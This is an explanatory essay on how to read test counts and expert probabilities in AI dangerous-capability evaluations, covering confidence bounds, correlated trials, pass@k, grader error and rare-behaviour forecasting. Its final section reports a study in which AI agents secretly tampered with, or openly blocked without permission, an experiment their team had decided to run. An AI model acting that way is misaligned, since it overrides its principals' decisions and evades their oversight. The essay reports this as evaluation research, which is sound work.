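# Sampled Failure Rates and Expert Credences in Estimates of Dangerous AI Capabilities

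## What a measured rate and an expert probability each mean

AI companies, and outside groups that check their work, publish estimates of how dangerous AI models are, including whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. These estimates include two kinds of number, a count from a test and a probability that somebody states after weighing the evidence. Both usually appear as percentages, often in the same paragraph, and readers easily confuse them.

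In a hypothetical evaluation, evaluators test a model on one harmful task, writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for a certain industrial controller. They write "0 of 300 attempts succeeded" and, a few lines later, "we think there is a 5% chance it could do this". A reader may wonder where the 5% came from if the model never succeeded.

The two statements are about different things, so both can be right. The zero describes 300 attempts made with particular prompts, tools and time limits. Once the evaluators have agreed on what counts as a success, it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The 5% is the probability that the model would succeed at least occasionally for a person who kept trying, which nobody has observed. The evaluators may think that 300 attempts are too few to catch a rare success. They may also suspect that better prompts would bring out more ability.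 *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it, and a failed performance does not prove that the competence is missing.

The 0 of 300 is a sampled rate, the share of test trials in which a named event occurred. The 5% is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The 300 attempts make up a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the usual subjects of these tests, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and psychological manipulation. It also states that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability, which is one reason evaluators report a credence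 alongside a result of zero.

In a risk report, a developer or outside evaluator publishes an argument about how large the risk from certain models is. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company, which makes the Claude models, to publishing one every three to six months, covering test results, safeguards and an overall assessment of risk. METR, an independent evaluation group, assessed the risk of misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

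Researchers often gather both kinds of number. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) pairs evaluations with expert elicitation, a structured way to get probabilities from experts, and calls the two complementary. Evaluations can measure a variable directly, while the experts in the elicitation study estimated quantities that no test had measured. They disagreed about which of five scenarios carried the most risk.

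### Two senses of "failure"

In the exploit test, the model failed 300 times out of 300, which is good news because the test measures a dangerous capability. Suppose the same evaluators send the model 300 harmful requests with its safeguards on, and it complies with six. They might report a failure rate of 2%, but each of these failures is bad news because the safeguards let a harmful request through. The model's 100% failure rate on the first test is therefore more reassuring than its 2% failure rate on the second.

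The meaning of "success" flips in the same way. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standardised tests) and found that common metrics included refusal rates and attack-success rates, in which a safeguard's failure counts as a success. The only dependable way to avoid confusion is to name the event, as in "the share of attempts that produced a working exploit" or "the share of harmful requests that the model answered".

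The two tests supply different evidence. Among the things that could support a case for safety, Anthropic separately lists assessments showing that models lack the ability to carry out irreversible sabotage and evidence that they lack the propensity (tendency) to deceive or sabotage. A single count can mix ability with propensity. If the invented model had refused to write exploits, it would also have scored 0 of 300, but that score would show very little about its skill. A reader needs to know whether the model tried and failed or refused before taking reassurance from a zero.

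### Variation between trials and lack of knowledge

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield working code on one attempt and broken code on the next. Risk analysts call this variation between trials aleatory uncertainty. Further study does not remove it. Someone who knew that a model succeeds in exactly 30% of attempts still could not predict which ones would succeed.

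Epistemic uncertainty, by contrast, is a lack of knowledge about what the rate is, or whether it is above zero, and more evidence can reduce it. The 5% in the example is almost entirely epistemic. Either the model would sometimes succeed or it never would, and a perfect investigation would move the credence to 100% or 0%. The 5% describes the evaluators' knowledge and does not mean that the model succeeds 5% of the time.

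Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, regard lack of knowledge as the main uncertainty in AI risk. The historical record is thin, and outside researchers often have no access to a model's internals. Developers do not design a model's inner workings piece by piece, so they have no blueprint for predicting what it will do. A rate alone cannot express this lack of knowledge. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about frequency-based probabilities in general, and notes that risk scientists often use subjective probabilities, which state an assessor's beliefs given what the assessor knows.

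Much published work blurs the distinction between measured rates and probabilities. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 relied mainly or wholly on pass-fail proportions, which some benchmark authors presented as "probabilities" of unsafe behaviour. The reviewers prefer "empirical rate", "observed frequency" or "sample proportion". These terms seem better, because "probability" encourages readers to apply the number to situations that the test never covered.

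### A credence spread over possible rates

People have disagreed about what "probability" means for about two centuries. Frequentists reserve the word for the results of repeated trials, while subjectivists use it for degrees of belief. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, decided that both schools were right and were talking about different things. They used "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, even if the trials happen only in a thought experiment, and "probability" for a numerical measure of a state of knowledge.

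A lottery basket holding coupons numbered 1 to 1,000 gives the belief scale a fixed meaning. A credence of 5% is the confidence a blindfolded person would have of drawing a coupon numbered 50 or less from the well-mixed basket. Credences defined this way can describe events that happen once or never.

Their definition of risk has three parts: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be. Both statements about the invented model concern likelihood, and they cover only one of the steps from a working exploit to a damaged plant. This is why *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that capability assessments show what models can do but do not directly measure the risk they pose.

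Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, described three ways to express likelihood. Analysts can state a frequency for something that repeats, or a probability for a one-off event such as a mission to Mars. When trials repeat, or could, but nobody knows the frequency, analysts can spread their credence over its possible values, which Kaplan and Garrick call "probability of frequency". Kaplan thought this third format the most useful, and it fits AI testing well.

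In the example of the invented model, an evaluator named Ana has seen the 300 unsuccessful attempts. For simplicity, she considers only three possible success rates under the test's conditions.

| Possible success rate per attempt | Ana's credence in that rate | Rate × credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 0.010% |
| Total | 100% | 0.014% |

Her credence that the rate is above zero is 4% + 1% = 5%, and this is the "5% chance it could do this". To get her probability that the next attempt will succeed, she multiplies each rate by her credence in it and adds up the results:

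P(next attempt succeeds) = (0.95 × 0) + (0.04 × 0.001) + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.00014

That is about 1 in 7,000. So the same person can report 0 of 300, 1 in 7,000 and 5% from the same evidence without contradicting herself.

Ben is certain that the success rate is exactly 0.014%. He and Ana agree about the next attempt, but not about whether an attacker who makes 10,000 independent attempts will succeed at least once. Ben puts the probability at about 75%, since 1 − (1 − 0.00014)^10,000 ≈ 0.75, and Ana puts it at only about 5%. She thinks that the model most likely cannot do the task at all, in which case more attempts won't help, but that if it can, 10,000 attempts are almost sure to be enough. A risk report that gave only the chance of success on the next attempt would hide this disagreement. Kaplan and Garrick use a coin to make the general point that the full spread of credence yields a probability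 for the next toss, but you cannot recover the spread from that probability.

Ana can reasonably still put 4% on "1 in 1,000" after 300 failures, because a model with that success rate would fail all 300 attempts about 74% of the time (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74). Kaplan gives a similar example with laboratory mice. If none of a hundred mice falls ill after a low dose, the experimenter can rule out a high illness rate but cannot tell one very low rate from another. Statisticians describe which rates a count excludes by giving an upper bound, the highest true rate still compatible with the count at a stated confidence level.

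Ana's table also depends on what she means by "could". She counted any success rate above zero. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* takes a stricter definition from philosophers, under which a system has a capability only if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". One success in 100 hardly qualifies, so Ana's credence would fall to nearly zero unless she also thought that better prompts might greatly raise the rate. Two experts who state 5% and 0.1% may therefore agree about the model and differ only in what they mean by "could".

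Kaplan insisted that the 5% should be more than an opinion. Following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, he held that the evidence determines the number, so two rational people with identical information must arrive at the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains, however, that orthodox Bayesians require only that a person's credences obey the rules of probability and change in the prescribed way when new evidence comes in. Under that standard, reasonable people can disagree. Experts on AI risk never have identical information, so on either view a 5% given without its evidence is much less useful than one given with it.

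### When a known rate should settle a credence

Sometimes a person should simply copy a known rate. The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), stated the rule that he named the Principal Principle. If someone is sure that the objective chance of an event is x, and has no evidence about the outcome that bypasses the chance, then that person's credence in the event should also be x. In symbols:

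C(A | ch(A) = x and E) = x

C is a reasonable person's initial credence, A the event, ch(A) its chance, and E the person's other evidence.

Lewis argues that someone who is certain a coin is fair should have 50% credence in heads on the next toss, even after learning that the coin landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses. The earlier tosses are relevant only as evidence about the chance, and this person is already certain of the chance (perhaps unreasonably, as Lewis allows). The rule that credence should match the known chance needs an exception for evidence such as a report from a reliable witness who saw how the toss came out. Lewis calls such evidence inadmissible. Schwarz's *Can evidence be inadmissible?* gives the plainest case, in which the evidence includes the fact that an event A did not happen. Credence in A must then be zero, whatever the chance was.

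Someone who is unsure of the chance of an event should average the possible chances, weighting each by their credence in it, as Ana did. In Lewis's example, someone has 27% credence that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Their credence in heads should be 62%.

AI testers sometimes come close to meeting Lewis's condition. If they have run one prompt through one model 50,000 times and plan to run it once more tomorrow, the sampled rate should largely determine their credence about tomorrow's run.

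The condition almost never holds for a one-off catastrophe. For example, nobody knows the chance that somebody will use the invented model to shut down a power grid next year. The test result of 0 of 300 is not that chance. It may not even match the model's chance of success in the test, because an observed frequency can differ from the underlying chance. A fair coin can land heads nine times out of ten, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats finite frequencies as evidence for a probability, but not conclusive evidence.

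It is also unclear which frequency to use. The encyclopedia gives the example of its author's chance of living to 80, which depends on whether he is grouped with men, non-smokers or philosophy professors. Similarly, an analyst could class an attack on a grid with attacks by amateurs, attacks on that country's utilities, or attacks that used AI, and some of these classes may have hardly any members. The evaluators also know things that the test rate leaves out, for example that real attackers can take months and combine the model with other tools.

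The same problem arises outside AI. *On probability in risk analysis of natural disasters* examines Åknes in Norway, where a rock slide of up to 100 million cubic metres threatens the tourist site of Geiranger. It concludes that reading probability as frequency is a fallacy when the data are so limited. Analysts can still state a credence about the slide, but because they have no measured rate to use, they have to defend it with everything they know about the mountain.

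The same holds for AI catastrophes, so a credence about one can rest on grounds outside a report's measurements. For example, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research was "very low", but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. METR gave no number for the risk.

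## How much a count of test failures can show

A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts could easily fail all 300 in the exploit test, but one that succeeds once in 10 almost never would. To find where the plausible rates stop, statisticians usually start from the binomial model. It assumes that every attempt has the same probability p of success and that one attempt's outcome has no bearing on another's. The probability of exactly k successes in n attempts is then

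P(k successes) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. For k = 0 the formula shrinks to (1 − p)^n. A model with a 1% success rate would fail 300 times running about 4.9% of the time, and a model with a 2% rate would do so only about 0.2% of the time.

### The exact interval and the rule of three

An upper bound needs a cut-off. At the usual 95% confidence level, analysts reject any rate under which a count this low would turn up less than 5% of the time. When there are no successes, they solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

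upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test finds no failures in 300 attempts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. This bound is the simplest case of the exact interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, which works for any count. If a model complies with six of 300 harmful requests, the exact 95% interval for its compliance rate runs from 0.7% to 4.3%. That interval is two-sided, allowing a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The same convention gives an upper end of 1.2% for 0 of 300, so a report should state which convention it uses.

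When a test produces no failures, the rule of three approximates the 95% upper limit on the failure rate as 3 divided by the number of trials, which is 1% for 300 attempts. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The usual source is a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded their fellow surgeons of the rule when many were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death, and recommended it for more than 30 cases.

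The 95% means that an analyst who always calculates bounds this way will set one below the true rate at most 5% of the time. This does not give the rate a 95% probability of being under 1%. That probability would be a credence, which requires combining the count with what the analyst believed before the test.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urged AI researchers to report a standard error with every score and to use the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95% interval. For a pass-fail test with n questions and an average score of s, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). This works well for the large question sets Miller mainly had in mind. But if a model fails all 300 attempts at a task, its score and standard error are both zero, so the interval contains only zero and wrongly implies that the model can never succeed.

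Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, an approximate formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval, and regard the Clopper-Pearson interval as wider than necessary. In a test for dangerous capabilities, an interval that is too wide is probably better than one that is too narrow. For a result of 0 in 300, the choice hardly matters, since the two-sided Wilson interval ends at 1.3% and the Clopper-Pearson interval at 1.2%.

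Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how many independent trials it takes before a run with no harmful outputs would be surprising. That number grows quickly as harmful outputs get rarer.

| True rate of harmful outputs | Trials needed for a clean run to have less than a 5% chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
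| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. A widely used one, AdvBench, has 520 prompts, and a model that produced harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of passing all of them. Kaur does not dismiss such suites as worthless. A run with no failures on AdvBench is good evidence against a harm rate of 1 in 100, but very poor evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000.

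### Repeated attempts at the same tasks

The 1% bound was calculated as if the 300 attempts were independent. Suppose instead that the evaluators wrote 30 exploit tasks and let the model try each one ten times. If a task is far beyond the model's ability, the nine failures after the first add almost no information. Statisticians measure this dependence with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if all tasks are equally hard for the model, and 1 if every attempt at a given task ends the same way.

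Survey researchers have long had the same problem, because people in one household or village tend to give similar answers. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) uses the correction that Kish published for surveys in 1965. With m attempts at each task,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = number of attempts ÷ design effect

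If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the 300 attempts give about as much information as 55 independent ones. By the rule of three, the upper bound is then 3/55, or about 5%, instead of 1%.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. Evaluators can't measure the correlation from a run with no successes, because the outcomes don't vary, so they have to borrow a value from other tests. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, and between 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests whether models can find and combine facts from several documents. Over the GAIA range, the bound for the exploit test would run from just under 4% to nearly 8%.

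The 5% is also rough because it comes from putting an effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur warns against this and suggests a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success rate drawn from a beta distribution. For the 30 exploit tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task, that model gives an upper bound of about 3.4%. If those attempts were perfectly correlated, the data would amount to only 30 independent trials, and the bound would be 9.5%. An evaluator could defend "a few percent" here, but not "1%".

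The 1% figure is still valid only as a bound on the model's average success rate on those particular 30 tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider set of similar questions). Readers of a dangerous-capability evaluation nearly always want the generalized figure, since an attacker is unlikely to choose one of the evaluators' 30 exploits.

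More attempts at the same tasks do little for the generalized figure. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, split the variance of an average success rate over M tasks with N attempts each into two parts:

variance = (variance between tasks ÷ M) + (average variance within a task ÷ (M × N))

Raising N shrinks only the part that comes from variation within tasks. In the exploit test with ρ = 0.5, the effective sample cannot exceed 60, however many attempts the model makes at each task. Three hundred different tasks with one attempt each would be far more informative, but writing them would take far more work.

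Treating related results as independent can make the standard error much too small. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. Assuming that all 400 attempts were independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure was 7.3. Miller found a threefold gap in real data from a reading test that asks many questions about each passage.

Some researchers now treat the task as the unit of analysis. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) uses 15 tasks with five attempts each. It calculates its intervals with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 15 tasks at random, with replacement, and keeps all five attempts at each. Intervals calculated over single attempts would have been about 1.5 times narrower. The cluster bootstrap doesn't help if a model solved none of its 30 tasks, because every redraw also gives a success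 rate of zero. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave correct intervals for grouped questions at every sample size.

The same reasoning applies to human red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, basing each one on the reply to the last, has run one trial. A second trial would require starting again with a different person or a fresh approach.

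### Several success rates from one set of runs

Suppose a stronger model takes the same test of 30 tasks, with ten attempts at each. It fails every attempt at 24 tasks. It solves three tasks once, two tasks five times and one task all ten times, for a total of 23 successes. The evaluators can summarise these results in at least three ways.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 23 of 300 attempts | 7.7% |
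| Success in at least one of five attempts | average over the 30 tasks | 15.0% |
| Tasks ever solved | 6 of 30 tasks | 20.0% |

Researchers write the chance of at least one success in k attempts as pass@k. To estimate it for a task that the model solved c times in N attempts, they take the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) ÷ C(N, k)

For a task the model solved once in ten attempts, pass@5 is 50%, because half of all groups of five attempts include the successful one. For a task it solved five times, pass@5 is 99.6%. The table's 15% is the average over all 30 tasks, including the 24 that the model never solved.

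Each of these rates is correct, and which one matters depends on the attacker. Pass@k matters for an attacker who can check whether an exploit works and try again, while success per attempt matters for one who has a single chance because failing would set off an alarm. The share of tasks ever solved is pass@k with k set to the number of attempts the evaluators made. It can only rise as they make more attempts, so it means little unless they report that number. For a safeguard that has to hold every time, the useful figure is the chance that it holds on all k attempts, which researchers write as pass^k.

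The overall success rate is not enough to calculate pass@k. With a 7.7% success rate per attempt, the formula for five independent attempts gives 1 − (1 − 0.077)^5, or about 33%, but the estimate from the runs themselves is only 15%. The formula treats every task as equally hard, but the successes are concentrated in a few tasks, and retrying the others doesn't help. Ana and Ben, in the earlier example, disagreed about 10,000 attempts for the same mathematical reason.

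Real runs can be even more lopsided. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. It succeeded in 200 of 1,024 runs, or 19.5%. It solved 10 tasks in all eight runs and 83 in none, so it solved 45 tasks, or 35%, at least once, compared with the 82% that the shortcut would have predicted.

Two models can also differ on one of these rates and tie on another. Milletarì and Kundu tested a model on about 500 business tasks before and after further training by reinforcement learning. The training clearly raised success per attempt, from 48% to 62% in one banking scenario. At pass@5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 it had almost vanished. The training seems mainly to have made the model more dependable at tasks it could already sometimes do. If these had been dangerous tasks, the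 reported risk would have jumped when measured by single-attempt rates but barely changed when measured by pass@20.

Evaluators who can run only a few attempts per task can estimate pass@k for a larger k by fitting a distribution of success rates across tasks. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), such estimates from five attempts per task were close to the results from 80. But when a model never succeeds, the standard estimate of pass@k and the usual estimate of its standard error are both zero for every k. Milletarì and Kundu warn that these zeros do not show that the true probability is zero.

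Published results do not always let readers calculate the rate they need. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, reported that four of 328 test prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur notes that the company sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. This count gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that led to a harmful response. Users receive individual responses, but readers cannot calculate the share of those that were harmful because the card does not state how many responses were harmful. In nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result reported with both an exact count of harmful events and an exact number of trials.

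### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

All of these calculations assume that the evaluators know which attempts succeeded. Often another AI model does the grading, and it makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. Its specificity is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. The share of attempts that it marks as successes is therefore

marked share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

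where the first product covers real successes that the grader catches and the second covers failures that it wrongly marks. Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (marked share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI graders, estimating sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample whose right answers are known.

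Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity marks 15 of 300 exploit attempts, or 5%, as successes. The corrected rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.87, or about 2.3%. That is roughly seven real successes, of which the grader caught about six. The other nine or so marked attempts were failures.

A corrected rate is less certain than it looks because the grader's sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a comparison of two experimental conditions in which the correction cut the difference from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2. Once the analysis allowed for uncertainty about the grader, the interval for the difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, so it was unclear which condition scored higher. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction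 formula becomes unstable when a grader does little better than chance, because the formula's denominator is then close to zero.

When successes are rare, even a good grader can greatly inflate the measured success rate. Suppose that a model succeeds in 1 of every 1,000 attempts and that the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In 10,000 attempts, the grader catches nine of the ten real successes but also marks about 100 of the 9,990 failures as successes. It therefore marks 1.09% of attempts as successes, about eleven times the true rate, and more than nine in ten of these are false alarms.

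The formula would fully correct for this if the evaluators knew the exact false-positive rate. If they estimated it from 1,000 known failures, of which the grader wrongly marked ten, the exact 95% interval would run from 0.5% to 1.8%. That range is 13 times as wide as the 0.1% they are trying to measure. Calibration sets are often smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimates its AI judge's specificity at 96.8%, based on three mistakes in 94 cases. With that estimate, any marked share below 3.2% gives a negative corrected rate, which the analysis sets to zero.

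People can catch false alarms by reading every attempt the grader marks, and 109 is few enough to read. But this won't find the successes the grader missed, which are the errors that matter when the reported count is zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that reported no defects in a batch of conversations with transaction agents, where human reviewers confirmed 23. The Rogan-Gladen formula can't correct for these misses, because a marked share of zero always gives a corrected rate of zero or less.

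Evaluators who have measured the grader's sensitivity can at least raise the upper bound by dividing it by that sensitivity. With 0 successes recorded in 300 independent attempts, the 1% bound becomes 1.1% if the grader catches 90% of real successes, and 5% if it catches only a fifth. The judge in *Catching One in Five* recognised about a fifth of the kinds of defect.

### Rates too low to test

Engineers who build aircraft controls met the limits of counting long before AI evaluators did. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, asked how long NASA would have to test a program that may fail with a probability of only one in a billion (10^-9) during a ten-hour flight. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the average time to a failure is

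10 hours ÷ −ln(1 − 10^-9) ≈ 10^10 hours

which is more than a million years. Running several copies at once divides the waiting time by the number of copies.

| Copies under test | Expected time until one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is not enough for a reliable verdict either. To keep the risk of rejecting a good system at 5% and the risk of accepting one ten times worse at 1%, the testers would have to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

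Fixing bugs during testing does not make the method practical. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that scientific grounds support only fairly modest claims of reliability.

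Butler and Finelli concede that testing can establish very low failure rates for a system that handles few inputs in real use and takes little time to test. Some AI tests come close to this, which gives AI evaluators an advantage over NASA. Nguyen's workstation completes about 250 coding runs an hour. At that rate, three million runs, enough to bound a success rate at one in a million, would take 500 days, or half a day on a thousand such machines. Writing anything like three million distinct tasks would be harder, and repeats of a few hundred would add little. The grader would also have to be extremely accurate, because a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 300 false alarms over three million runs.

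Engineers have tried to get around the problem by combining programs and multiplying their failure rates. If three separately written programs vote on every output, and each fails once in a million runs, the chance that at least two fail together is about 3 in a trillion, provided their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible test could confirm independence at such low rates. Experimenters can check it at higher rates, and there it has turned out to be false. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would have if the failures were independent.

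A developer who multiplies the miss rates of several AI safeguards also assumes that their misses are independent. If they are, three safeguards that each miss 1 attack in 100 would together miss 1 in a million, but if the same attacks get past all three, they would together miss 1 in 100. Butler and Finelli disliked the only two options they saw for life-critical software, which were to settle for a reliability level that tests can confirm or to stop trying to establish reliability by experiment.

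## From the test's failure rate to behaviour in use

A failure rate low enough to pass a test can still be too high for a product with millions of users. Suppose evaluators send a model 300 harmful requests and it refuses them all. If the trials are independent, the 95% upper bound on its compliance rate is 1%. If people then send the released model 10,000 more requests of the same kind, it could comply with about 100 of them, because the test has not ruled out a compliance rate just under 1%.

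### Scaling a rate to many uses

If every use carries the same probability p of the event, and the uses are independent, then

expected number of events in N uses = p × N

P(at least one event in N uses) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

N should include only uses in which the event could happen, so here it is the number of harmful requests, not the number of conversations.

| True rate | Chance of no event in 300 test trials | Expected events in 10,000 uses | Chance of at least one event in 10,000 uses |
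|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 100 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.97% | 0.01 | 1.0% |

A model with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would nearly always pass the test, and would then more likely than not produce the event in use. For rude replies, the expected number is probably what matters, but even one set of working instructions for a nerve agent may be too many. To keep the chance of at least one event in 10,000 uses below 5%, the rate has to be under about 5 in a million, and evaluators would need about 584,000 independent trials without an event to show that.

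Real requests also vary in risk. Suppose one of the 10,000 requests has a 50% chance of getting a harmful answer and the others have none. A random sample of 300 would miss the dangerous request 97% of the time. So evaluators would like to know how likely the riskiest requests are to get a harmful answer, including requests they never tried.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) develops a way to estimate this. The method starts from the fact that a query the model refuses today might still work once in 100,000 tries. Each query therefore has its own probability of producing the harmful output, and a test that records one answer per query loses most of that information. The method has four steps.

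1. They draw a sample of queries (usually 100 to 1,000) and measure each query's probability p. They either collect many answers to the query or calculate how likely the model is to write one particular harmful sentence.
2. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high.
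4. They extend the line to a rarer share, such as the top 1 in 100,000, and convert the score found there back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel, whose upper tail is close to a straight line on this scale.

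Suppose, for illustration, that among 1,000 test queries the riskiest 1% each have at least a 1 in a million (10^-6) chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% at least a 1 in 10,000 (10^-4) chance. This tenfold step in rarity multiplies the exponent by two-thirds, from -6 to -4, and the line implies that every further tenfold step does the same. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10^-2.67, or 1 in 460. The worst in 100,000 should have a probability of about 10^-1.78, or 1 in 60, so a developer would have good reason to worry even after seeing no harmful answers.

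To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 further queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Of the forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, so some of the others must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Forecasting too high is the safer error, since a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

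Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact sentence, which is a poor stand-in for harmful help in general. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers collected at least 100 answers to each query and searched them for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when every query has its own probability:

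P(at least one event) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This reduces to the simpler formula when all the probabilities are equal. Forecasts that extrapolated from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000 were off by a factor of about 20 on average. Many tiny probabilities add up, so the chance of at least one harmful output could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one.

The method needs some probabilities above zero, because if the ten riskiest queries never produce a harmful answer, there is no line to extend. It therefore can't be applied to a result of 0 in 300 alone. Its estimates also depend on which ten queries happen to rank highest, and those ten may not reach far enough into the tail. The researchers tested extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude, while popular models handle billions of queries a day. Above all, they assume that queries in use come from the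 same distribution as the test queries and differ only in number. That assumption fails when attackers adapt to the model or customers find new uses for it.

### Scenarios built to find failures

Test validity is how far a test result carries over to the situation the reader cares about. A common threat to it is that evaluators design tests to make a model misbehave. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) did this openly in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They placed models in simulated workplaces as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and had another AI model play the colleagues and the computer systems. In one scenario, the agent works at an AI company and objects to an experiment its team has decided to run.

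Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did something covert in one of 20, and the other ten models did nothing covert in their 200 combined runs. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team.

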